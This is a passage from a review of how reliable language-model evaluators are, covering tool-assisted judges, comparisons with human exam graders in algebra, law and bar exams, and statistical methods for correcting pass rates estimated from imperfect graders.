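Computer code is a useful test of what tools add, because an evaluator can either read a program or run it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured how well eight models judge code by reading alone. The models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, given only a description of the task, the function's name and inputs, and the code. The researchers then ran tests to find out which functions worked.

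GPT-4-turbo was the best evaluator overall. It accepted 72% of the working Java functions but also 50% of the faulty ones, for a kappa of 0.21. In Python it accepted 46% of the working functions and 35% of the faulty ones, for a kappa of 0.10. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of the working Java functions and 79% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished working functions from faulty ones. Four prompts gave similar results.

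These models are old, and the evaluators could not see the other parts of a project that some functions rely on. Current models would probably do much better, given their high scores on JudgeBench. The study is still a reasonable baseline for the first experiments with tools, because those used models of about the same generation.

### Tools for facts, code and mathematics

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added three tools to evaluators that choose the better of two responses. The fact checker splits a response into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for support. The code checker runs any code and can write extra tests for it. The maths checker uses the same code interpreter to verify calculations.

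A language model first decides which tools to use by answering set questions about each response, such as whether it would benefit from running code. A model then reads all the tool results and the responses and makes a choice. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary evaluator decides instead.

The table compares this system with two ordinary evaluators, both using GPT-4o. One has a simple prompt to pick the better response. The other has the longer ArenaHard prompt, which includes an instruction to write its own answer first.

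| Test | Ordinary evaluator | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

For the factual test, the researchers planted one to three errors in one of two similar answers. Compared with the simple prompt, the fact checker scored 18 points higher, but the ArenaHard prompt scored 15 points higher without any tool. The fact checker's 2-point advantage over ArenaHard is well within the margin of error for 100 pairs. A developer who compared tools only with the simple prompt would greatly overestimate their value. Three human annotators chose the right answer 77% of the time when they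 did not declare a tie.

The gain on programming is large, but the ordinary evaluators did worse than chance. They chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, while guessing would score 50%. The correct programs came from an existing dataset and the faulty ones from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may have favoured text resembling their own. Running the code therefore helped partly by overriding a bias. Measured from 50%, the gain is 22 points instead of 34.

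Tools did not help consistently in mathematics. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the evaluators with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard evaluator without tools beat all of them. These problems are unusually hard for any evaluator based on GPT-4o. If the model misunderstands a word problem when solving it, it will probably misunderstand it again when writing a program to check the answer. Tools helped both evaluators on RewardMATH, which pairs a correct solution with a randomly chosen incorrect one and does not select problems that GPT-4o gets wrong.

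On simple programming tasks, where ordinary GPT-4 evaluators already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced new errors. On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points, largely because the system fell back on the ordinary evaluator 74% of the time.

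The researchers examined 30 of the failures on these general questions. In nine, the system chose the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18 cases, including six of those nine, the evaluator was wrong both with and without tools.

When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the staged procedure, accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four test sets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model also often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

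### Training an evaluator to use code

Xu and colleagues dealt with this weakness by training. Their evaluator, TIR-Judge, learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the kinds of attempt that earn a reward. The reward for each attempt was

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 · V)

C is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the output had the right format and the evaluator made at most three tool calls, all without errors. A correct verdict reached through code that produced an error therefore earned only a tenth of the full reward. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, the evaluator earned the full reward only if it did not use code, which trained it not to use code where it was unlikely to help.

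The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version at choosing the better of two responses. This version learned from its own attempts, without examples from a stronger model.

| Subject of the responses | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Basic programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
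| Questions across many academic subjects | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

Without training, access to code made almost no difference on average, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on checkable instructions from 57.4% to 34.0% when the model scored responses one at a time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023) similarly found that prompting problem-solving models to use tools brought little benefit because they often called the tools incorrectly.

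After training, the largest gain was on instructions that a program can check, such as to include a certain number of Os. The smallest was in graduate-level science, where an evaluator often needs to know a fact that it can't calculate. The contrast was similar on RewardBench 2, where evaluators pick the best of several responses. TIR-Judge scored higher than Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but much lower on factual accuracy (64.8% to 82.7%).

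Part of the improvement in the table comes from the training rather than the code. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code switched off. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the tool itself helps. The version with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

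TIR-Judge beat strong evaluators that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring responses one at a time and 7.7% when comparing them. Some larger text-only models still did better. On JudgeBench, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 73.7% for the best version of TIR-Judge.

More capable models can also misuse tools. When it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on average across the five subjects above, but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, a broader test. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on the number of tool calls, which the model sometimes used up without reaching a verdict.

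### Scientific answers and web searches

*CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes an evaluator that checks final answers to scientific questions requiring calculation. It uses executable tools to convert units, allow for rounding and recognise answers written in different formats. For example, if the reference answer is 25 metres per second, such a tool can establish that 90 kilometres per hour is the same speed. This makes the comparison more reliable, but checking only the final answer can't reveal whether a correct number came from a faulty method.

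An evaluator that lacks a fact and has no reference answer may need to search. TALE, a system covered in the survey by You and colleagues, searches when its existing evidence does not support a verdict. It keeps a record of its queries, the evidence it finds and its reflections on that evidence.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, measured how search affects an evaluator's ability to judge reasoning about coding tasks. Their evaluator, VERA, can look up technical claims, such as how a library function behaves. A second stage lowers the score if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning ignored this. The table gives the probability that an evaluator scores correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning, so guessing would give 0.50. All three evaluators use GPT-4o-mini.

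| Coding task | Plain evaluator | VERA without search | VERA with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Resolving issues in real software | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Summarising code | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding bugs | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Search helped on all four tasks. On three of them, though, VERA without search had already improved on the plain evaluator by more than search then added, presumably because its instructions are more detailed. The exception was resolving software issues, where the result is least certain because the set contains only 21 examples of correct reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues call search the dominant reason for VERA's improvement, which is true only in comparison with the ambiguity stage.

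### Newer comparisons

A survey by You and colleagues also compared five evaluators that carry out explicit checks with three that only reason in text. The five include systems in which several models check different aspects of an answer, so not all of them use external tools. They reported "no uniform agentic advantage". On RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators notice subtle errors regardless of style, TIR-Judge, one of the five, scored 83.7% and the best text-only evaluator scored 73.9%, but the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%.

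The survey seems to understate TIR-Judge's score on JudgeBench. It lists 66.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, slightly below the best text-only evaluator's 67.7%, but that figure matches Xu and colleagues' result for a 4-billion-parameter version scoring responses one at a time. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.0%, and the survey's figures for the other two benchmarks come from that version. With this correction, TIR-Judge leads the three text-only evaluators on all three benchmarks.

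The other four systems still scored only 44.8% to 51.9% on JudgeBench. One of them, VerifiAgent, chooses a tool based on the type of reasoning. It scored 45.5% with Qwen3-8B, while Xu and colleagues measured 67.5% for the same model comparing responses without tools. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a poorly matched checking procedure can make an evaluator worse.

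These benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of responses, so an evaluator seldom needs outside evidence. But if an agent reports that it emailed a loan schedule, an evaluator has to check the mailbox to know whether it did. *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains 516 agent trajectories from 155 tasks and lets evaluators interact with the environment where the agent worked. Evaluators that did so performed consistently better than those that only read the trajectories. On web search tasks, however, an unstable connection could affect the verdict.

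*Agent World Model* (2026) suggests that code checks and a model's judgment work best together. The researchers trained agents with rewards from three kinds of evaluator. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter agent's scores on two tests of tool use after training with each.

| Evaluator that set the rewards | BFCLv3 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the trajectory | 55.5 | 10.6 |
| Code checking the database and the final answer | 60.0 | 5.6 |
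| Language model that also receives the database changes | 65.9 | 11.2 |

Code alone tended to reject successful runs when the simulated environment had faults, while the model alone had no direct evidence of what had changed. These scores measure the trained agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the evaluators' verdicts were.

No experiment appears to vary the number of steps an evaluator must check and compare the results with and without tools. The survey describes none, and You and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not isolate the effect of tool use. Models in *The Deterministic Horizon* did far better with a search program on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, but they were solving the puzzles rather than evaluating solutions. The ledger example implies that the advantage of code should grow with the length of the task, but this is still a prediction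 for evaluators.

### Incomplete tests and criteria that code cannot check

When an evaluator misreads a task, running code can make the mistake harder to notice. The program that charges account E's fee at the wrong time gives $1,386 on every run, so the evaluator's repeated answers will agree closely. The exact figure may also look more convincing than a paragraph of reasoning that expresses doubt. A second program is a useful check only if the evaluator rereads the rule and might interpret it differently.

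Tests can also be incomplete. An evaluator might check the ledger by confirming that the five balances add up to the right total. This would catch a missing deposit, but not a transfer credited to the wrong account, because the total stays the same.

Professionally assembled tests have similar gaps. Crupi and colleagues checked their dataset of programming problems for unreliable tests before using it. In 59 of 460 problems, the supposedly correct solution failed the problem's tests. In another 27, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as zero, passed every test.

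*More with Less* (2026) found gaps of this kind when it compared two systems that translate scientific programs. An automatic check compiled and ran each translation and examined its output. A language model then reviewed 999 translations from both systems and flagged 117 as wrongly passed. The most common reasons were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). Since a model made these judgments, some may be wrong, but they suggest that reading a program can reveal faults that running it misses.

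Developers can improve a set of checks if they have labelled examples. Pezeshkpour (2026, *AutoPyVerifier*) had a language model write Python checks, then revised them based on how well they predicted the labels. The revised checks improved F1 by up to 55 points over the first drafts. The typical gain was smaller, but the largest shows how poor a model's first attempt at a check can be. This is a risk for evaluators that write a new program for every answer, because they always rely on first attempts.

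Many criteria can't be checked by a program. Code can confirm that a letter to a customer mentions the late fee, but not that it explains the fee clearly or apologises in a suitable tone. An evaluator can use code for the parts of a rubric that can be calculated and judge the rest by reading. It then has to give each part its proper weight, since precise results on minor criteria could distract it from a serious fault that code can't detect.

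### Formal proof checkers

In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof, written in a precise artificial language, follows from the axioms and earlier results. This avoids the problem of incomplete tests, because a proof covers every case its statement describes, not just a limited number of inputs. The checker applies the same rules to every step, so its reliability doesn't decline as proofs get longer, as a language model's might.

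The checker certifies that the formal statement is true, which is useful only if the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that no account in a ledger ever goes below zero, and represents the balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so withdrawing $50 from an account holding $30 leaves a balance of 0. The theorem is therefore true for any list of transactions, and Lean will accept the proof, although it doesn't show whether a real account would be overdrawn.

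The same difficulty arises when an evaluator uses a checker on a solution written in ordinary language, because a model first has to translate it. The survey by You and colleagues describes two such systems. MATH-VF translates each step into a formal language and then has models and tools verify it. HERMES links a chain of mathematical reasoning to formal proofs of its intermediate steps. According to the survey, a flawed translation limits every later judgment. If the translation leaves out a condition, the system may accept a proof of an easier theorem. If the model can't find a formal version of a sound argument, the system may reject a correct solution.

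Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This again depends on careful reading, but usually of much less text, because a theorem and its definitions may take up one page even when the proof takes up hundreds.

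## Evaluators compared with human examiners in practice

Schools, universities and examination boards use rubrics to grade large amounts of work that counts towards students' results, and a growing number of studies compare LLM evaluators' grades with those of working examiners. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

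### Algebra and short answers

*Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) reports some of the most favourable results. The study used 18,000 worked answers to 20 college algebra questions, such as finding the equation of a line from its slope and one point. Language models had written the answers, and people had marked each one right or wrong. Three OpenAI models compared every answer with the answer key and replied only "True" or "False". The majority of ten verdicts from GPT-4o matched the human marks on 91.9% of answers, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4.1 nano and 94.5% for GPT-4.1 mini. Single verdicts matched almost as often.

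The human graders accepted 44% of the answers, so a grader could not score well by always giving the same verdict. The published rates imply that GPT-4.1 mini accepted about 95% of the correct answers and rejected about 94% of the incorrect ones, for a kappa of 0.89.

Agreement on individual questions ranged from 67% to 100%. On its worst question, GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. On another, people rejected 94 of the 900 answers, and each of the three models accepted about 88 of those. The models may all make the same mistake, or the people may have required something the key did not state, such as a particular form of the answer. Bhandari and Pardos did not examine the misclassified answers.

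This mainly tested whether the models could recognise a correct final answer, like comparing the last balance of a loan schedule with a reference. The models had no instructions to check the steps.

Short answers can be much harder to grade when there is no exact answer to match. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which models scored schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions. The best systems, which combined several models trained on graded answers to a single question, agreed with human raters less than the raters agreed with each other. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 without such training did far worse than systems from 2012. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions, probably because the grader has to decide whether a child's unusual wording shows understanding.

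Hardy found no relationship between how well human raters agreed on a question and how well models scored it, but with only ten questions, the estimate cannot rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Published results from other studies of the same answers may also be too favourable, because many of these studies left out some of the questions or the standard measure of agreement. Hardy suspects that they were hiding poor results.

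*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, compared the Brazilian model Sabiá with two human reviewers. Each made 200 yes-or-no judgments on rubric criteria. The kappa between the two reviewers was 0.82, and Sabiá's kappas with them were 0.69 and 0.64. Sabiá's most common mistake was to accept a criterion that the reviewers had rejected.

### Competition problems and a chat-based exam

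Zahradník and Šuppa (2025), in *Trojsten Benchmark*, tested GPT-4 on Slovak high-school competition problems in mathematics, physics and programming. The reference solutions average about 650 words, so a grader has to follow an argument, not just recognise an answer. GPT-4 turned each reference solution into a 10-point rubric and graded with it. The human grades used for comparison came from five university students with experience of marking these competitions and, for the entrants' solutions, from the original competition marking.

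| Solutions | Human grades | Average distance from GPT-4's grade | Average excess in GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 120, written by models | Following GPT-4's rubric | 1.05 points | +0.90 |
| The same solutions | Without the rubric | 1.87 points | +1.11 |
| 50, written by competition entrants | From the competition | 2.2 points | +1.1 |

When GPT-4 and the human examiners used the same rubric, overgrading accounted for about 93% of GPT-4's total error. The larger gap without the rubric suggests that the rubrics were also a problem. Minor errors, such as miscopied equations, appeared in 45% of the rubrics. About 10% required students to include every approach in the reference solution when one was enough, and 6.5% gave no credit for a correct alternative.

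Agreement among the human graders had a kappa of only 0.35, but ordinary kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 10. Zahradník and Šuppa do not report the average distance between two human graders' grades, so it is unclear how much of the 1.87 points reflects normal differences between people.

In a chat-based exam, an evaluator's grading procedure can matter more than the choice of model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam in which GPT-5.2 updated its assessment after every turn and based the final grade on this running record. When Claude Fable 5 graded 40 finished transcripts, each as a whole, its grade matched the original in 35% of cases and was within one level in 80%. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 grade the whole transcripts too, and concluded that the difference came from the procedure, not the model.

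The original evaluator apparently gave the top grade too easily because it did not sufficiently discount what students said only after detailed prompting. To apply that discount, an evaluator has to connect each contribution with the help that came before it, and a running record may lose that connection. The evidence that the original grades were too high is limited, since people regraded only ten cases.

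### The Polish appeal-chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part of its entrance exam, candidates have two hours to read a case and draft a judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, submitted judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model. The official examining committee graded these judgments by its usual standards. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental ("cardinal") errors.

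GPT-4o graded the same three judgments, with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

| Criterion (maximum points) | Committee: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
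| Flow of logic (10) | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o graded all three far above the pass mark. GPT-4o's grades for the best and worst judgments were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 points for the committee's. More than three-quarters of the amount by which GPT-4o's grades exceeded the committee's came from two criteria, the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts.

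The committee found errors that GPT-4o missed. Claude's judgment cited articles of law that do not exist. GPT-4.1's judgment, which the committee said "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", addressed a legal problem that the case did not contain and quoted rulings with little connection to it. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided, and its ruling on costs did not fit its reasoning. Finding such errors requires comparing distant parts of the judgment or checking it against the case and the statute.

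The failure is severe, but the test used only one evaluator, one prompt and three scripts. GPT-4o dates from 2024. It was also much too generous in the proof tests by Ma and colleagues, even when given a reference solution and marking scheme, while the reasoning model o3 was not. A current model might therefore do much better on the Polish judgments.

Some of GPT-4o's leniency may also come from the set-up. Its eight criteria did not include cardinal errors, so it had no instruction to fail a judgment for one, and it could not look up whether a cited article existed. All three judgments were poor, so the study does not show how GPT-4o would have graded a good one.

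The human marks are also open to doubt. Karp and colleagues report that the committee criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Both criticisms can't be right for the same case, so either the committee or the report of its comments is wrong. The study also reports no second, independent marking. Still, ordinary differences between examiners are very unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

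### The Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three trained human examiners with 26 LLM evaluators, using newer models. They all graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam held for the study. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

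The regulation combines a fairly mechanical check of whether the conclusion matches the model answer with a more interpretive judgment of the reasoning. The researchers measured agreement within each group of graders using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the ten answers to two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among three leading evaluators (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On the five answers to the remaining question, alpha was 0.68 among the evaluators but −0.34, worse than chance, among the examiners.

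The disagreement arose mainly from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The regulation awards a right conclusion 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but has no rule for this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 evaluators, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the stricter examiner's reading of the regulation.

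Scores described as "near" still differ in some real ways. The three leading evaluators gave these answers nine scores, seven of which were 5.5 or 6. The regulation reserves that level for acceptable reasoning, and it is mostly a point or more below the majority's scores.

A high alpha among evaluators doesn't show that they agree with the examiners. The study includes all the scores from the examiners and the three leading evaluators, which allows a direct comparison. On the 12 uncontested answers, two examiners differed by an average of 1.1 points out of 10, and so did an examiner and an evaluator. On the three contested answers, the average difference was 3.9 points between two examiners and 2.2 between an examiner and an evaluator. The evaluators seem closer to the examiners here because they gave middling scores, which are never very far from either side, even though no examiner gave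 a middling score on two of the three answers.

### A fair comparison with human graders

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 exam scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.5 points apart on average. With so many graders, this gap is larger than the usual difference between two of them. If the grades roughly follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen graders would differ by about 2 points.

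Nagl also warns that studies often compare an evaluator with the average or majority grade of several people but compare the people only with each other. This favours the evaluator, because averaging removes some individual errors. If the correlation between any two human graders is ρ and their errors are independent, another equally good human would correlate with the mean of m graders at

ρ · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

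In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions covered by the survey, the reliability of a single human grader was 0.63, and the evaluator's grades correlated at 0.76 with the mean of three human graders. If 0.63 is treated as the correlation between two graders, the formula gives a correlation of 0.73 between a fourth human and that mean. The evaluator therefore did about as well as another person, although comparing 0.76 directly with 0.63 would suggest that it did much better.

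The table compares evaluators with human graders where the sources allow a reasonable comparison.

| Work | Measure | Human graders | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian entrance exams | Kappa with a human reviewer | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| Thai bar exam, uncontested answers | Average distance from an examiner | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| German case solutions (BenGER) | Correlation with the mean of three graders | 0.73 (estimated) | 0.76 |
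| German public-law mock exam | Weighted kappa with the instructor | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last row comes from another study in Nagl's survey, which used only 16 student scripts. The evaluator had a sample solution and a grading scheme, and without them its weighted kappa was 0.58. These aids lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders, so they do not help every model.

The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1's grades matched the experts' slightly more closely than non-experts' grades did. On long agent runs, though, a second trained annotator was slightly more accurate than the best evaluator.

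### When the human answer is wrong

An evaluator and a human may disagree because either has made a mistake, or because the question or rubric allows more than one answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded physics benchmarks, distinguishes the model's wrong answers from correct answers that the grader rejected and from faulty questions or reference solutions. Many of the rejected correct answers were in an equivalent mathematical form that a rule-based grader did not recognise.

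*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems. Physicists contributed the problems with solutions, and a world expert could solve most of the problems in about a day or less. The researchers at first concluded that Astra had got several wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every one of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

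The false verdicts came from wrong reference answers, not from an LLM evaluator. Chandra and colleagues had avoided using an LLM evaluator because it could introduce its own errors, and had rewritten most of the problems to have numerical answers that they could compare directly. After the final runs, they also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used.

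Errors in human labels matter more as evaluators improve. Suppose people wrongly label 4% of loan schedules as correct or incorrect, and the evaluator's errors are independent of theirs. An evaluator that is wrong on 25% of schedules will disagree with the labels 27% of the time and be right in 11% of those disagreements. An evaluator that is wrong on 2% will disagree 5.8% of the time and be right in about two-thirds of those cases. When a strong evaluator disagrees with a label, the label may therefore be more likely to be wrong than the evaluator.

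*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 answer keys without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had questioned. Claude's objections held up on 125 questions, including 59 of the 94 that all twelve tested models had missed and on which at least eight had given the same alternative answer. On questions that divided the leading models, most of the objections were about ambiguity, and only 4 out of 60 were that the key was simply wrong.

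Agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, because the models may have learned the same misconception, and the auditor may share it. The researchers have released the questions for clinicians to review. Removing the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points but barely changed the models' ranking.

### Exam rules and complexity

Real exams hold evaluators to rules that most benchmarks leave out. Nagl explains that under German exam law, an examiner must not penalise the same error twice. If a candidate carries the wrong balance into month 12 of the loan schedule, the examiner deducts marks for that error once and judges the later months by the candidate's own figures. An evaluator must therefore work through those months with the incorrect balance while remembering that it is incorrect. *Hard2Verify*, by contrast, marks every step that builds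 on the error as wrong. German law also forbids marking a well-argued alternative solution as wrong. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on either requirement.

Exams also have pass marks, so a consistent bias matters. Nagl points out that an evaluator's grades can correlate perfectly with the examiner's even if every grade is three points too high. This bias would not affect a ranking of candidates, but it could change who qualifies for a profession.

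These studies provide much less evidence about the effect of complexity itself. The algebra answers and the Polish judgments differ in length, subject, language, whether there is one right answer, and what the graders had to assess. Comparing GPT-4o's 92% agreement on algebra with its excess of more than 50 points on each Polish judgment therefore cannot show how accuracy changes with the number of steps. Many of the samples are also small, and several of the evaluators are old. Having current models regrade the Polish judgments, and also grade some written by human candidates who passed, would show how much of the failure was specific to GPT-4o.

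## What grading errors do to results when no human checks them

The exam studies could measure an evaluator's errors because people had graded the same work. In everyday use, a developer more often has an evaluator grade thousands of outputs and reports the share that passed, without any human grades. That share depends on the evaluator's errors as well as the quality of the outputs.

### How errors change a pass rate

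Suppose a model writes correct loan schedules 60% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 schedules, it accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones. It therefore reports a pass rate of 62%, close to the true 60%, because the 8 incorrect schedules it accepts nearly offset the 6 correct ones it rejects.

Now suppose the schedules get longer. The model still gets 60% of them right, but the evaluator's true positive rate (TPR) falls to 70%, a drop like the one Zhou and colleagues found on harder problems. Out of 100 schedules, the evaluator accepts 42 correct ones and 8 incorrect ones, so the reported accuracy is 50%. The developer will think the model is worse at long schedules, when in fact the model is just as accurate and the evaluator is worse at grading them.

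If b is the true pass rate and TNR the true negative rate, then

reported rate = b · TPR + (1 − b)(1 − TNR)

Solving for b gives the correction formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

b = (reported rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

| Schedules | True pass rate | Reported | Corrected with the right error rates | Corrected with the short-schedule error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
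| Short (TPR 90%, TNR 80%) | 60% | 62% | 0.42 / 0.70 = 60% | 60% |
| Long (TPR 70%, TNR 80%) | 60% | 50% | 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% | 0.30 / 0.70 = 43% |

A developer who measures the error rates on short schedules and uses them to correct results on long ones gets 43%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 50%. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates on tasks as difficult as those the evaluator will grade.

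The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so it magnifies any sampling error in the reported rate, even when the error rates are right. On the long schedules, it doubles that error. In tests by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted 46% of working Python functions and 35% of faulty ones, which would make the divisor 0.11 and multiply the sampling error by about nine.

### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

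Suppose experts check 100 of the long schedules and find 60 correct. The evaluator passes 42 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. It grades 10,000 more schedules that no human has checked, and passes half of them.

The simplest way to combine the two samples is prediction-powered inference. It takes the evaluator's pass rate on the large sample and adds the average difference between human and evaluator grades on the small one. Here the evaluator passed 50 of the 100 schedules and the experts passed 60, so the estimate is 50% + 10% = 60%.

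Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the evaluator's error rates and the pass rate together. They work with failure rates, but the method is the same for pass rates. Let θ be the pass rate, T the true positive rate and F the share of incorrect outputs that the evaluator accepts. It will then pass a share R = θT + (1 − θ)F of all outputs. The method looks for the θ, T and F that make the observed counts most probable, by maximising

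42 log(θT) + 18 log(θ(1 − T)) + 8 log((1 − θ)F) + 32 log((1 − θ)(1 − F)) + 5,000 log R + 5,000 log(1 − R)

The terms with small counts come from the schedules that experts checked, and the last two come from the evaluator's verdicts on the rest. The last two terms alone cannot determine the pass rate, because an R of 50% is equally consistent with a pass rate of 60% and a TPR of 70%, or a pass rate of 43% and a TPR of 90%. The human labels rule out the second combination, since an evaluator with a TPR of 90% would hardly ever reject 18 out of 60 correct schedules.

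With few human labels, the estimate can still drift towards implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting T and F to 75% credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the true value with 75% probability given the human labels. In the example, T must lie between about 63% and 76%, and F between about 14% and 29%. The ranges narrow with more human labels. They will sometimes exclude the true rate, which introduces a small bias, but restricting the rates also reduces random error.

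The improvement over existing methods is modest. The restrictions reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for outputs the evaluator is more confident and less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Since mean squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having at most roughly 10% and 43% more human labels. They were largest when labels were scarce.

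All these methods assume that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being graded. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also tells testers to validate LLM evaluators against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve reliability. It is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US. It builds on a draft standard that the US standards agency, NIST, opened for comment until March 2026 (announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The word "representative" alone doesn't require the sample to match the graded outputs in difficulty or to have a minimum size, so a tester could comply with a sample that contains only a handful of the hardest tasks.

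### How many human labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much an evaluator's grades can add to a set of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones, then n human labels combined with any number of evaluator verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half, so the evaluator can at most halve the number of labels needed, if its agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it grades. Their reasoning is that an evaluator no better than the model it grades will typically meet this condition when judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

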